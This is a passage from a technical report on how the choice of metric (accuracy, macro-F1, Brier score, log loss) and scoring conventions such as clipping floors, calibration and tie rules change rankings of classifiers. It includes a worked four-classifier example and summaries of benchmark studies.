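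Later work has narrowed this finding. Berta and colleagues report that large models trained in a single pass over a very large dataset, as language models usually are, are often well calibrated because they have little opportunity to overfit individual examples. Fine-tuning such a model for a specific task usually involves several passes over a small dataset, and the miscalibration tends to return.

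Miscalibration varies a lot between tasks. Lavi and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on two text datasets. On film reviews labelled positive or negative, temperature scaling cut log loss by 28%, from 0.503 to 0.363, with accuracy unchanged at 0.868. On messages labelled with one of six emotions, it cut log loss by only 5%, from 0.167 to 0.158. Miscalibrated networks can also be underconfident. The uncorrected ImageNet network in the table above had a Brier score of 0.487 and an error rate of 21%. Even if every error had scored the maximum of 2, the errors would have added only 0.42, so the network must have given too little probability to the correct class in many of the cases it got right.

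These patterns affect early stopping, which keeps the version of a model from training that does best on validation data. Calibration loss and refinement loss usually reach their lowest points at different times, so stopping at the lowest validation log loss gives a compromise that minimizes neither. Berta and colleagues propose stopping when the log loss after temperature scaling is lowest, because that loss estimates refinement loss, and then recalibrating the chosen version.

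The image experiments covered two networks and three datasets, with ten training runs for each combination. Applying temperature scaling after ordinary early stopping improved test log loss, and the proposed rule, stopping on the rescaled log loss, improved it further. Stopping on accuracy was less consistent. The proposed rule also helped on most tabular datasets with at least 10,000 cases, where stopping on accuracy often gave a poor log loss even after temperature scaling. It often led to better accuracy than stopping on raw log loss, too. The results were noisier on small or easy datasets.

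Stopping on accuracy can be reasonable. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) studied a theoretical model where the strength of regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting, is chosen instead of the stopping time. Choosing it by error rate and then applying temperature scaling gave the lowest test error and very good calibration. Accuracy and refinement loss agree closely in simple models like this one. On real validation sets, accuracy is a coarser guide because it changes only when a predicted label changes.

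### Comparing models before or after recalibration

People who want to choose a model disagree about whether Model 1 or Model 2 should rank first on log loss.

Ferrer and Ramos think a comparison should use the probabilities the user will receive. If Model 2's log loss is lower as delivered, its probabilities are better, and the reason for the difference doesn't matter to the user. They also reject the common claim that a miscalibrated system is unfit for serious use, because such a system can still lead to better decisions than a calibrated one that separates the classes less well. In their view, calibration metrics are for developers, who can use them to decide whether a correction is worth adding. They see no practical purpose in reporting a system's calibration if nobody can change the system.

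Comparing models after recalibration is useful because temperature scaling fits one parameter in seconds, while better refinement may take a new model. Choosing by raw log loss can therefore mean rejecting the model with more potential over an easily fixed fault. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) adds that differences in overall confidence can hide other trends in calibration between models, and that temperature scaling removes this confounder. Early stopping on the rescaled loss applies the same reasoning to versions of a single model.

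These positions are closer than they look, because Ferrer and Ramos also tell developers to add a correction whenever it lowers the expected loss, and the corrected classifier is then the one to score. The choice between raw and corrected scores depends on whether someone will recalibrate the model before it goes into use. If so, and if labelled cases from the intended setting are available, every candidate should get the same type of correction, fitted on the same held-out data, before the comparison. Model 1 then wins by 0.639 to 0.717. If the model will go into use unchanged, the raw scores are the right ones to compare, and Model 2 wins on log loss.

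Recalibrated scores can be too optimistic when the data a model is used on differ from the data used to fit the correction. Ferrer and Ramos note that this mismatch seems to harm calibration more than the ability to separate classes. A temperature fitted on one hospital's patients may be wrong for another's, and Model 1, which depends on the correction, would then lose some of its lead over a model that needed none. If such a shift is likely, it is worth testing the correction on cases from a second source before relying on the recalibrated ranking.

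## Computing the scores so that the comparison is fair

Two people can score the same saved forecasts and get different numbers, because the formulas leave some choices open. Most of these choices are harmless if they are the same for every classifier. But software often applies a default without reporting it, and sometimes applies different defaults to two classifiers in the same comparison.

### Zeros and the clipping floor

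Log loss becomes infinite if a model gives probability 0 to the true class of even one case, and exact zeros are common in models built from counts. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026), which extracts readable rules from collections of decision trees, describes the cause. If all five training cases in a leaf of a tree belong to one class, the raw frequencies give that class probability 1 and every other class 0. Large logits also produce zeros, and so does rounding, as when a file that stores two decimals turns 0.004 into 0.

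There is no agreed value for the floor at which software clips probabilities. *An experimental comparison of performance measures for classification* (Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Modroiu, 2009) used 10⁻⁵. According to scikit-learn's documentation for *sklearn.metrics.log_loss*, the default was 10⁻¹⁵ until version 1.2, which replaced it with the machine epsilon of the data type, the gap between 1 and the next larger number it can represent. The table shows the log loss, in natural logs, for one case whose true class was given a probability of zero.

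| Floor | Used by | Loss for one zero | Added to the average over 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00098 | scikit-learn, 16-bit numbers | 6.9 | 0.007 |
| 0.00001 | Ferri and colleagues | 11.5 | 0.012 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | scikit-learn, 32-bit numbers | 15.9 | 0.016 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | scikit-learn before version 1.2 | 34.5 | 0.035 |
| 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | scikit-learn, 64-bit numbers | 36.0 | 0.036 |

If one team saves its forecasts as 32-bit numbers and another as 64-bit, the second team's log loss penalty is more than twice as large for each zero it assigns to the true class. Converting all forecasts to 64-bit before scoring removes the difference. The clipping floor for 16-bit numbers is high enough to distort the scores of ordinary forecasts too. A uniform forecast over 2,000 classes should have a log loss of 7.60, but clipping lowers it to 6.93.

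scikit-learn's developers disagreed about whether to have a floor at all. In the discussion of jeremiedbb's *MAINT Clean up deprecations for 1.5* (2024), the code change that stopped users from setting their own floor, one developer objected to a metric that modifies the forecasts it scores, and another also preferred to return infinity. They kept the floor, partly because the library's model-search tools might need a finite value. Infinity is the correct score for a classifier that rules out something that then happens. But it can't rank two classifiers that each do this once.

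Clipping also makes log loss slightly improper. If a classifier gives probability 1 to one of 1,000 classes and 0 to the rest, a floor of 0.00001 raises the sum of its probabilities to about 1.01. The classifier gets the same log loss for predicting 0 for the true class as for predicting 0.00001.

Removing zeros before scoring is better than clipping them. If the logits are available, ln p(y) is the true class's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits, which needs no floor. For two classes whose logits differ by 50 in the wrong direction, this gives a log loss of 50, while the clipped 64-bit version gives 36. For models based on counts, the builder can smooth the counts. The Laplace correction adds one to each class's count, so with three classes the five-case leaf gives (0.75, 0.125, 0.125), and a miss gives a log loss of 2.1.

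Smoothing can greatly reduce log loss. Obregon replaced an older method's raw frequencies with smoothed estimates on 23 datasets. For rules extracted from random forests, the median reduction in log loss was 71.9%, with no detectable difference in macro-F1. Because raw frequencies can be zero, the size of such a reduction also depends on the floor applied to probabilities before taking the log.

Where zero probabilities remain, the evaluator should replace them with the same floor for every classifier and report how many cases had a zero on the true class. If z of N cases did, lowering the floor from a to b adds (z/N) ln(a/b) to the average log loss. With ten such cases in 1,000, lowering the floor from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁵ adds 0.23, which can be enough to change which classifier scores best.

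Ferri and colleagues suspected that the handling of zeros also explains why studies disagree about how similar log loss and the Brier score are. Across 30 datasets and six learning algorithms, they found an average rank correlation of only 0.63 between the two, whereas earlier work had found a strong correlation. They also noted that one of the earlier studies used only two-class problems.

### Scales for the Brier score and log loss

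The Brier score has three common scales.

| Version | Range | Score of a uniform forecast, 10 classes | To get the sum form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over classes | 0 to 2 | 0.90 | no change |
| Half the sum | 0 to 1 | 0.45 | multiply by 2 |
| Mean over classes | 0 to 2/K | 0.09 | multiply by K |

For the Brier score, Ferri and colleagues average the squared errors over classes. scikit-learn sums them, but by default halves the sum when there are only two classes. The `scale_by_half` option, added in version 1.7, can override this default. Log loss also varies in scale because some authors, including Ferri and colleagues, use base-2 logarithms. Multiplying a base-2 log loss by 0.693 converts it to natural logs.

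Scoring a uniform forecast is an easy way to identify an unfamiliar program's conventions. With ten classes, a Brier score of 0.09 means that the program averages over classes, and a log loss of 3.32 instead of 2.30 means that it uses base 2.

As with skill scores, the choice between summing and averaging the Brier score over classes can't change a ranking on a single test set, but it can change a ranking based on the average over datasets with different numbers of classes. Suppose classifier A's summed Brier score is 0.02 better than B's on a two-class dataset and 0.10 worse on a 100-class dataset. On average, A is 0.04 worse. If the scores are means over classes, A is 0.01 better on the first dataset and 0.001 worse on the second, so on average it is 0.0045 better.

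### Two formulas for macro-F1

Two different formulas are called macro-F1. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, call the mean of the per-class F1 scores "averaged F1" and the version based on mean precision and mean recall "F1 of averages". They show that the results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently.

Heidelberg University's *Macro F1 and macro F1* explains that the question arose from a paper whose macro-F1 was well above the mean of the F1 scores it listed for 18 classes. It also gives an extreme case with two classes. A classifier labels 10,100 cases A, of which only 100 are A, and labels 100 cases B, all correctly. Class A has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01, and class B has the reverse. Both F1 scores are 0.02, so averaged F1 is 0.02. Average precision and average recall are both 0.505, so F1 of averages is 0.505.

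F1 of averages is never lower than the average of the per-class F1 scores, because the harmonic mean is a concave function, and a concave function of averages is at least the average of the function. The two scores are equal only when precision equals recall for every class, which means the classifier predicts each class as often as it occurs. According to Heidelberg University, the difference can reach about 0.02 in typical cases. Many published comparisons between classifiers are decided by smaller differences than this.

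The page also gives a reversal on balanced data, with 10,000 cases in each of three classes. The second classifier is strongly biased toward class B.

| | Predictions of A, B, C | Correct in A, B, C | Accuracy | Averaged F1 | F1 of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 7,500 / 15,000 / 7,500 | 3,500 / 5,000 / 3,500 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.411 |
| Classifier 2 | 3,000 / 24,000 / 3,000 | 2,000 / 8,000 / 2,000 | 0.400 | 0.362 | 0.465 |

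The bias lowers averaged F1 and raises F1 of averages, even though both classifiers get 12,000 cases right. The main reason to prefer averaged F1, as researchers at Heidelberg University do, is that a summary of per-class results shouldn't rise when precision and recall move apart within each class.

Opitz notes two advantages of the second formula. It stays a little closer to the name, since the final step is a harmonic mean, and it gives a score of exactly 1/K to any guesser that ignores the input. But it is harder to interpret, because it multiplies the precision of each class by the recall of all the others. It is still in use, for example in *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021). If a paper reports per-class scores, readers can average them to check which formula it used.

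### Classes missing from the test set

If a class has no test cases and the classifier never predicts it, its F1 is 0/0. By default, scikit-learn's *f1_score* averages only over classes that appear in the true labels or the predictions, so it leaves this class out. If the user includes the class in a list of classes to score, its F1 counts as 0 unless the zero_division option sets it to 1 or drops it from the average. In an example from Baygin and colleagues with an absent third class, the same predictions have a macro-F1 of 0.667 when the library infers the classes and 0.444 when the user lists all three.

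The default can also treat two classifiers differently on the same test set. Suppose classes A and B have 500 cases each, class C has none, and both classifiers have an F1 of about 0.9 on each of A and B. One classifier never predicts C, and the other predicts it once.

| Rule | Never predicts C | Predicts C once |
|---|---|---|
| Classes in the true or predicted labels (default) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| All three classes, undefined F1 = 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
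| All three classes, undefined F1 = 1 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Only classes with test cases | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Under the default, one wrong label in 1,000 lowers the score by a third. Ferri and colleagues exclude any class without test cases. This is the best rule for a comparison because the list of classes then depends only on the test set. The wrong label still counts as a false negative for the true class.

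A missing class doesn't make any term of log loss or the Brier score undefined, but it should keep its column. Deleting the column and rescaling the rest turns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into (0.667, 0.333), which lowers the log loss for a case of the first class from 0.511 to 0.405. scikit-learn also assumes that the columns are in alphabetical order. If they are ordered low, medium, high, it treats the first column as "high" and returns a plausible but wrong score without an error.

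### Tied top classes

When the highest probabilities tie, accuracy and macro-F1 depend on the software's tie rule. NumPy's argmax function, which many programs use, picks the first of the tied columns. A forecast that always gives every class the same probability is therefore scored as predicting the class in the first column. If 90% of cases belong to that class, the forecast's accuracy is 0.90, but with the columns in another order it might be 0.05.

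Ties for the highest probability are common in small decision trees, nearest-neighbour models and rounded files. If 40 of 1,000 cases have a two-way tie that includes the true class, accuracy can vary by 0.04 depending on the order of the columns. If each of those cases gets half credit, column order no longer affects accuracy. For macro-F1, one can break the ties at random many times and average the results. Log loss and the Brier score need no tie rule.

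### Averaging over folds or pooling

In cross-validation, each part of the data, called a fold, serves once as the test set for a model trained on the rest. For every score except macro-F1, averaging the fold scores weighted by fold size gives the same result as scoring all the predictions together.

Suppose a class has ten cases, one in each of ten folds, and the classifier finds five of them and makes five false positives. The pooled F1 is 10/20 = 0.5. If the false positives fall in the folds where it missed the case, five folds score 1 and five score 0, so the mean is also 0.5. If one false positive falls in each fold where it found the case, those five folds score 0.667, the other five score 0, and the mean is 0.333. The mean changes with the random split even though the labels are the same.

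Pooling is therefore the better choice for macro-F1 when some classes are small. Because it mixes predictions from several models, the pooled score describes the training procedure rather than any one model. Readers need to know which method a paper used. Baygin and colleagues ran software that checks whether reported scores are arithmetically possible. A set of fold averages passed the check when entered as fold averages, but was flagged as inconsistent when entered as scores from one pooled test set.

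### The paired standard error

Even with identical conventions, a small difference between two classifiers may be due to chance. Log loss and the Brier score are averages over cases, so this is easy to check. For each case i, let d(i) be classifier A's loss minus classifier B's loss on that case, and let D be the average of d(i) over the N cases. Then

s² = Σ (d(i) − D)² / (N − 1)

standard error of D = s / √N

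and an approximate 95% interval for the true difference is D ± 1.96 standard errors.

Taking the differences case by case usually gives a smaller standard error, because the same cases tend to be hard for both classifiers. Suppose each classifier's log loss has a standard deviation of 0.9 across cases, and the two losses have a correlation of 0.9. The standard deviation of the differences is then 0.40. With 2,000 cases, the standard error is 0.009, so a difference of 0.03 is more than three standard errors. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate test sets would give a standard error of 0.028, and the same difference would be only about one standard error.

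The formula also works for accuracy, where each d(i) is −1, 0 or 1 and is nonzero only when exactly one classifier is right. If A alone is right on 40 of 1,000 cases and B alone on 25, A's accuracy is 0.015 higher, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.031. McNemar's test, which Baygin and colleagues recommend for paired decisions, uses the same two counts.

Baygin and colleagues also show how wide the interval for a single accuracy can be. With 40 test cases, an accuracy of 0.95 has a 95% interval of 0.835 to 0.986. The interval narrows to 0.924 to 0.967 with 400 cases and to 0.943 to 0.956 with 4,000.

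All these intervals assume independent cases. In another of their examples, 700 recordings came from only ten people. Treating the recordings as independent gave an accuracy interval of 0.829 to 0.881, while resampling whole people gave 0.677 to 0.916. Where cases come in groups, the evaluator should resample whole groups or, if the groups are of similar size, average d(i) within each group before computing the interval. Fold averages have no exact interval, because the models share training data. None of these methods measures how much the result would change if someone retrained the models.

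### How a few cases decide a log loss comparison

Suppose A's log loss is 0.02 lower than B's on 998 of 1,000 cases. On the other two, A gives the true class a probability of 0.000001 and B gives it 0.05, so A's loss is 10.8 higher on each. These two cases add 21.6 to A's total relative to B's and the other 998 subtract 20.0, so A's average log loss is 0.0017 higher. The same two cases could raise A's average Brier score relative to B's by at most about 0.0022, a tenth of their effect on average log loss.

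The paired standard error here is 0.015, almost entirely due to the two cases, so the interval runs from −0.028 to 0.032 and the comparison is undecided. But if such cases make up 0.2% of the population, about one in seven test sets of this size will contain none. A would then appear to be better on every case, with a standard error close to zero.

Sorting the cases by the size of d(i) shows how much of the total difference comes from the top ten. These cases should stay in the score, because log loss is meant to penalise confident mistakes. If a case is mislabelled, its label should be corrected for every classifier.

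### Bootstrapping macro-F1

Macro-F1 isn't an average over cases, so the formula for the paired standard error doesn't apply. The usual replacement is the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly drawing new test sets from the original.

1. Draw N cases at random from the test set, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute macro-F1 for both classifiers on these same cases, and subtract one from the other.
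3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as a 95% interval.

The smallest classes usually determine how wide this interval is. If a classifier finds five of the ten cases in a class and makes five false positives, its F1 for that class is 10/20 = 0.50. Finding one more case raises it to 12/21 = 0.57. In a class a hundred times larger with the same error rates, finding one more case raises F1 by only 0.0007.

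If the classifier's true recall on a class with ten test cases is 0.5, it will find between three and seven of them in 89% of test sets. With five false positives, the class's F1 ranges from 0.33 to 0.64 across those test sets, which changes macro-F1 by 0.03 in a ten-class problem. If the other nine classes have 1,000 cases each and similar error rates, the ten-case class accounts for about 90% of the variance of macro-F1. Adding 10,000 cases of the common classes would hardly narrow the confidence interval for macro-F1, but adding 50 cases of the rare class would narrow it noticeably.

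The bootstrap works poorly for very small classes. A class with three cases is missing from about 5% of the resamples, so the rule for absent classes matters again. Drawing each class's cases separately avoids this but treats the class shares as fixed. The interval can also be too narrow. A classifier with a true recall of 0.8 finds all ten cases of a class 11% of the time, and every resample then has perfect recall.

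### What to state alongside the scores

Another person needs the following to reproduce a ranking:

- the software and version, the number type of the forecasts, the clipping floor, and how many true classes received a probability below it
- the base of the logarithm and the scale of the Brier score
- the macro-F1 formula, the classes in the average, and the value of an undefined F1
- the rule that turns forecasts into labels, including thresholds and ties
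- the number of test cases in each class, and whether the scores are pooled or averaged over folds
- the paired difference between classifiers, with its interval, the method, and the unit of resampling
- a file with the true labels and the full forecasts, unrounded

The file is the most useful item, because readers can use it to recompute the scores under any other convention. Rounded scores are a poor substitute because several confusion matrices can produce the same ones. In an example from Baygin and colleagues with 100 positive and 900 negative cases, nine confusion matrices fit the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity reported to two decimals, but only one fits the values reported to four decimals.

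## Finding out why the metrics rank classifiers differently

The true labels and full forecasts are enough to trace a ranking reversal to its cause. The four main checks are to look at the cases with the largest losses, recalibrate the forecasts, compare F1 class by class, and look at the cases where the classifiers predict different labels. The example below needs all four, because a different classifier comes first on each metric.

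### One test set with four winners

The test set has 80 cases of class A and 10 each of the rare classes, B and C. In each forecast below, the first number is the probability of the predicted class.

| Classifier | Right labels (A, B, C) | Wrong labels | Forecast when right | Forecast when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 4, 4 | 12 rare cases called A | 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | the same |
| 2 | 78, 4, 4 | 12 rare cases called A, one A called B, one A called C | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60, with 0.35 on the true class |
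| 3 | 79, 4, 4 | 12 rare cases called A, one A called B | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 11 as in Classifier 2, and two with 0.000001 on the true class and the rest on the predicted class |
| 4 | 68, 9, 9 | 2 rare cases called A, six A called B, six A called C | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | the same |

The next table gives the scores, with the best value in each column in bold. The last row is the class-frequency forecast, which assigns every case the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

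| Classifier | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.88** | 0.691 | 0.237 | 0.645 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.661 | 0.162 | **0.339** |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.676 | **0.139** | 0.483 |
| 4 | 0.86 | **0.782** | 0.352 | 0.665 |
| Class frequencies | 0.80 | 0.296 | 0.340 | 0.639 |

Macro-F1 ranks the classifiers 4, 1, 3, 2 from best to worst, and log loss ranks them in the reverse order. Classifiers 1 and 4 have a higher log loss than the class-frequency forecast. That can only happen if a classifier has calibration loss (see the section on calibration), so recalibration should help both.

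### Whether the differences are larger than chance

The first step is to compute each difference's paired standard error, because a difference that may be noise is not worth explaining. If Classifiers 2 and 3 mislabel the same cases, except for the one A case that only Classifier 2 calls C, Classifier 3's log loss is 0.145 higher, with a standard error of 0.181, and its Brier score is 0.022 lower, with a standard error of 0.019. Classifier 1's accuracy is 0.02 higher than Classifier 4's, with a standard error of 0.047 if Classifier 4 finds every rare case that Classifier 1 finds.

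None of these differences is reliable on 100 cases. On 10,000 cases with the same proportions, the standard errors would be a tenth as large, and each difference would be at least four standard errors. The rest of the example assumes 10,000 cases but still gives counts per 100.

### The worst cases

Log loss and the Brier score each split into a part from the cases the classifier labels correctly and a part from the cases it labels incorrectly. Because of rounding, the two parts may not add up exactly to the total.

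| Classifier | Log loss from right labels | Log loss from wrong labels | Brier score from right labels | Brier score from wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.636 | 0.000 | 0.236 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.147 | 0.052 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.092 | 0.392 | 0.013 | 0.126 |
| 4 | 0.439 | 0.225 | 0.206 | 0.146 |

Almost all of Classifier 1's log loss comes from its 12 errors, which is typical of an overconfident classifier. Two thirds of Classifier 4's log loss comes from cases it labels correctly, because it never gives any class a probability above 0.60.

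Classifier 3 has a different problem. Sorting its cases by log loss shows that 57% of its loss (0.276 of 0.483) comes from the two cases where it gave the true class a probability of one in a million.

Clipping all probabilities to a minimum of 0.01 shows how much the log loss ranking depends on those two cases. Classifier 3's log loss falls to 0.299, and it moves ahead of Classifier 2, at 0.339, into first place. The floor also lowers Classifier 1's log loss, from 0.645 to 0.561, because Classifier 1 gives the true class 0.005 when it is wrong. A floor of 0.002 doesn't change Classifier 1's log loss and still puts Classifier 3 first, at 0.331. Classifier 3 would lead if it had given the true class a probability of only 0.0014 in those two cases.

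So log loss and the Brier score disagree about Classifiers 2 and 3 because of two cases in 100. On the other 98, Classifier 3's average log loss is 0.113 lower than Classifier 2's. The next step is to read the two cases. If their recorded labels are wrong, Classifier 3 will probably win on both scores once the labels are corrected. If the labels are right, the true class is one that Classifier 3 had ruled out in 2% of cases, and anyone who relies on small predicted probabilities should prefer Classifier 2. Clipping at 0.01 helps find the cause of the disagreement, but the clipped score shouldn't replace the original one in the final comparison.

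### Recalibration

Classifier 1 gives its predicted class a probability of 0.99 but is right 88% of the time. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 1.97 changes its forecasts to (0.88, 0.06, 0.06). This lowers its log loss from 0.645 to 0.450 and its Brier score from 0.237 to 0.218.

*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that log loss comparisons should use each model's best temperature, because comparing models at poorly chosen temperatures can produce an arbitrary ranking. That means recalibrating all four classifiers. The table uses temperatures fitted on the test set, which is acceptable only in an illustration like this.

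| Classifier | Best temperature | Log loss before | Log loss after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 0.645 | 0.450 | 0.237 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.339 | 0.219 | 0.162 | 0.157 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 0.483 | 0.482 | 0.139 | 0.142 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.665 | 0.502 | 0.352 | 0.251 |

Recalibration moves Classifier 1 ahead of Classifier 3 on log loss but still leaves it well behind Classifier 2, so miscalibration explains only part of why Classifier 1 leads on accuracy and Classifier 2 leads on log loss. The rest of the difference arises because Classifier 2 is less confident when it is wrong (0.60) than when it is right (0.80), which helps a user spot doubtful labels. Classifier 1 gives 0.99 either way, and no temperature can separate identical forecasts. The example exaggerates this gap because a real classifier's right and wrong forecasts overlap.

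Classifier 3 is poorly calibrated even though its best temperature is close to 1. Its predictions should be much less confident on the two extreme cases and more confident on the other 98, so the fitted temperature is a compromise that helps neither group. It is therefore useful to look at the worst cases before recalibrating.

Temperature scaling also leaves room to improve Classifier 4's probabilities. It gives every predicted label the same confidence, 0.86, but Classifier 4 is right for 68 of the 70 cases it calls A and for only 18 of the 30 it calls B or C. A different correction replaces each forecast with the class shares among all cases that received it. For cases called A, the new forecast is (0.971, 0.014, 0.014), and for cases called B, it is 0.60 for B and 0.40 for A. This lowers Classifier 4's log loss to 0.307 and its Brier score to 0.183, but Classifier 1's only to 0.439 and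 0.217.

These figures are the exact refinement losses of the two classifiers, since each produces only three different forecasts. Classifier 4 separates the classes better than Classifier 1, but its probabilities are less well calibrated. It came last on log loss and Brier score because of this poor calibration, which can be fixed without changing its predicted labels.

### F1 class by class

The F1 scores of the individual classes show where Classifier 4's lead on macro-F1 comes from.

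| Classifier | F1 for A | F1 for B | F1 for C | Recall for A | Recall for B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.571 | 0.571 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.918 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.975 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.924 | 0.533 | 0.571 | 0.988 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.907 | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Classifier 4 has the lowest F1 of the four on class A, but by only 0.023. Its F1 on each rare class is 0.149 higher than Classifier 1's, and the rare classes have two thirds of the weight in macro-F1 although they are only one fifth of the cases. The other three classifiers each correctly identify 40% of the rare cases. The small differences between them come from one or two A cases that they misclassify as B or C.

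Software often prints two other averages of F1. Weighted F1 weights each class by its number of cases, and here it gives the same order as macro-F1, with 0.869 for Classifier 4 and 0.858 for Classifier 1. Micro-F1 pools the counts of all classes. Baygin and colleagues point out that it equals accuracy when every case has exactly one label, so in that setting it adds no information beyond accuracy.

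The per-class check can also reveal a classifier that has learned little. *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy* (2026) compared models that detect engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration in videos of students. A large video model had the best mean accuracy, 56.68%, about three points ahead of the others. But its mean macro-F1 was 43.92%, 3.78 points below that of the paper's own much smaller model. For confusion, the large model was 68.86% accurate, labelling 94.5% of the majority cases correctly but only 10.9% of the minority cases. If that label has two values, these figures imply that about 69% of the cases are in the majority class, so always predicting that class would have been about as accurate.

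### The labels that changed

The last check compares the labels case by case. If Classifier 4 finds every rare case that Classifier 1 finds, exactly one of the two is right on 22 of the 100 cases. Classifier 4 correctly labels ten rare cases that Classifier 1 called A, but it mislabels 12 A cases that Classifier 1 got right, so its accuracy is two percentage points lower. Classifier 4 is still better if missing a rare case is more than 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. A later section covers this kind of comparison.

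The predicted labels can also change while the classifier stays the same. All the scores so far assume that the predicted label is the most probable class, but a different rule could predict a rare class whenever its probability is at least 0.30.

- **Classifier 1** keeps all its labels. When it misses a rare case, it gives the true class 0.005, the same as it gives that class on a genuine A.
- **Classifier 2** gave the true class 0.35 on all 12 rare cases that it missed. The new rule corrects every one of them, and its macro-F1 rises from 0.661 to 0.964.
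- **Classifier 3** gains in the same way on all but its extreme cases, and it also passes Classifier 4.
- **Classifier 4** keeps all its labels, because it never gives a second class more than 0.20. Its macro-F1 stays at 0.782.

Classifier 2 goes from last to first on macro-F1 while its log loss and Brier score stay the same. The size of the jump again comes from the made-up forecasts, and a real threshold would have to be chosen on validation data. But for real classifiers too, if the macro-F1 ranking reverses when every classifier gets a tuned labelling rule, the original ranking was mostly due to the original rule.

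### Eighteen metrics on thirty datasets

There is little evidence on how often the metrics rank classifiers differently outside made-up examples. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) notes that only a few studies have measured the correlations between the rankings that classification scores produce, and the first it names is the 2009 comparison by Ferri and colleagues.

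They used 30 small and medium-sized datasets of 80 to 5,000 cases, half with two classes and half with more. On each dataset they trained six kinds of model: a decision tree, naive Bayes, logistic regression, a small neural network, nearest neighbours and a boosted set of ten trees. Twenty rounds of five-fold cross-validation gave 600 results per dataset. They computed 18 metrics for each result, correlated the metrics' rankings of the results within each dataset, and averaged the correlations over the datasets. These are the rank correlations for the four scores in this report.

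| | Macro-F1 | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Macro-F1 | | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Brier score | | | 0.63 |

The Brier score correlated more strongly with accuracy than with log loss, although the Brier score and log loss are both proper scores. Log loss correlated most strongly with AUC, which measures only how well a classifier orders the cases. Ferri and colleagues attribute log loss's weak correlations mostly to its penalty for predicted probabilities of zero, which several of their six methods can produce.

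The metrics agreed much less on imbalanced data. Accuracy, macro-F1 and balanced accuracy ranked classifiers almost identically on balanced datasets but less similarly on imbalanced ones. The paper contradicts itself on the effect of the number of classes. Its introduction and conclusions say that the metrics differ more on multiclass problems, but its results section reports slightly stronger correlations between metrics for those problems.

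These numbers are mainly of historical interest because the models are old. The test folds were also tiny (16 cases for the smallest dataset), and Ferri and colleagues ranked results across folds as well as models. A fold full of hard cases makes every model look worse on every metric, which probably raises the correlations. A correlation of 0.95 also doesn't show how often the same model is best on both metrics.

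Their simulations give more information about when each metric ranks the worse classifier first. They generated pairs of two-class classifiers on 100 cases, one about 95% accurate and the other about 90%, added noise, and counted how often each metric got the ranking wrong. They repeated this 10,000 times at each noise level.

When the test labels were noisy, choosing by accuracy or macro-F1 gave the wrong classifier in about 29% of comparisons on average, compared with about 31% for the Brier score and 33% for log loss. When the predicted probabilities were noisy, the error rate was about 9% for the Brier score and 18% for accuracy and macro-F1. Log loss was fairly reliable when the probabilities were slightly distorted, but it was the worst of the four metrics under large distortions because many probabilities ended up at 0 or 1. A team that doubts its test labels therefore has some reason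 to prefer accuracy or macro-F1. If the labels are clean but the probabilities are unreliable, the Brier score gives more reliable choices.

### How often the best model changes

*TabBioMed* reports the number of datasets on which the winner changes, which is the more useful figure. It ranked 23 models on each of 48 two-class datasets by ROC-AUC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher predicted probability than a random negative one, and then by four other metrics. PR-AUC is a similar measure computed from precision and recall.

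| Metric compared with ROC-AUC | Median rank correlation | Datasets where the best model changes |
|---|---|---|
| PR-AUC | 0.926 | 19 of 48 |
| Brier score | 0.674 | 26 of 48 |
| Log loss | 0.608 | 28 of 48 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.130 | 44 of 48 |

The PR-AUC row shows that correlations like those of Ferri and colleagues don't measure how often two metrics have the same winner. Two metrics with a rank correlation of 0.926 still had different winners on 40% of the datasets.

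Here too, the metrics disagreed more on imbalanced datasets. On the 25 datasets where the larger class had at most twice as many cases as the smaller, the Brier score ranked a different classifier first than ROC-AUC did on 10, and log loss did so on 13. On the 23 more imbalanced datasets, these counts were 16 and 15. The median rank correlation between ROC-AUC and log loss fell from 0.705 to 0.489.

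The overall leader changed as well. RealTabPFNv2.5, a neural network pretrained on many tables so that it can predict on a new one without the usual training, had the best average rank on ROC-AUC, at 6.30. On log loss its average rank was 8.91, and TabICLv2, a model of the same kind, led with 6.83. A support vector machine moved up to second on log loss, with an average rank of 7.79 compared with 12.31 on ROC-AUC. The best model on expected calibration error ranked second to last on ROC-AUC, which fits the earlier point that calibration error alone can't rank classifiers.

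There are good reasons not to apply the figure of 28 out of 48 to multiclass problems. TabBioMed's comparison of metrics covers only two-class datasets, and it uses log loss as the main score for its multiclass tasks. It also compares metrics against ROC-AUC, while most people want to know how accuracy or macro-F1 compares with log loss. Finally, the ten best models showed no statistically significant differences from one another across the benchmark's full set of 94 tasks, so any small change, even a different random split, can produce a new winner.

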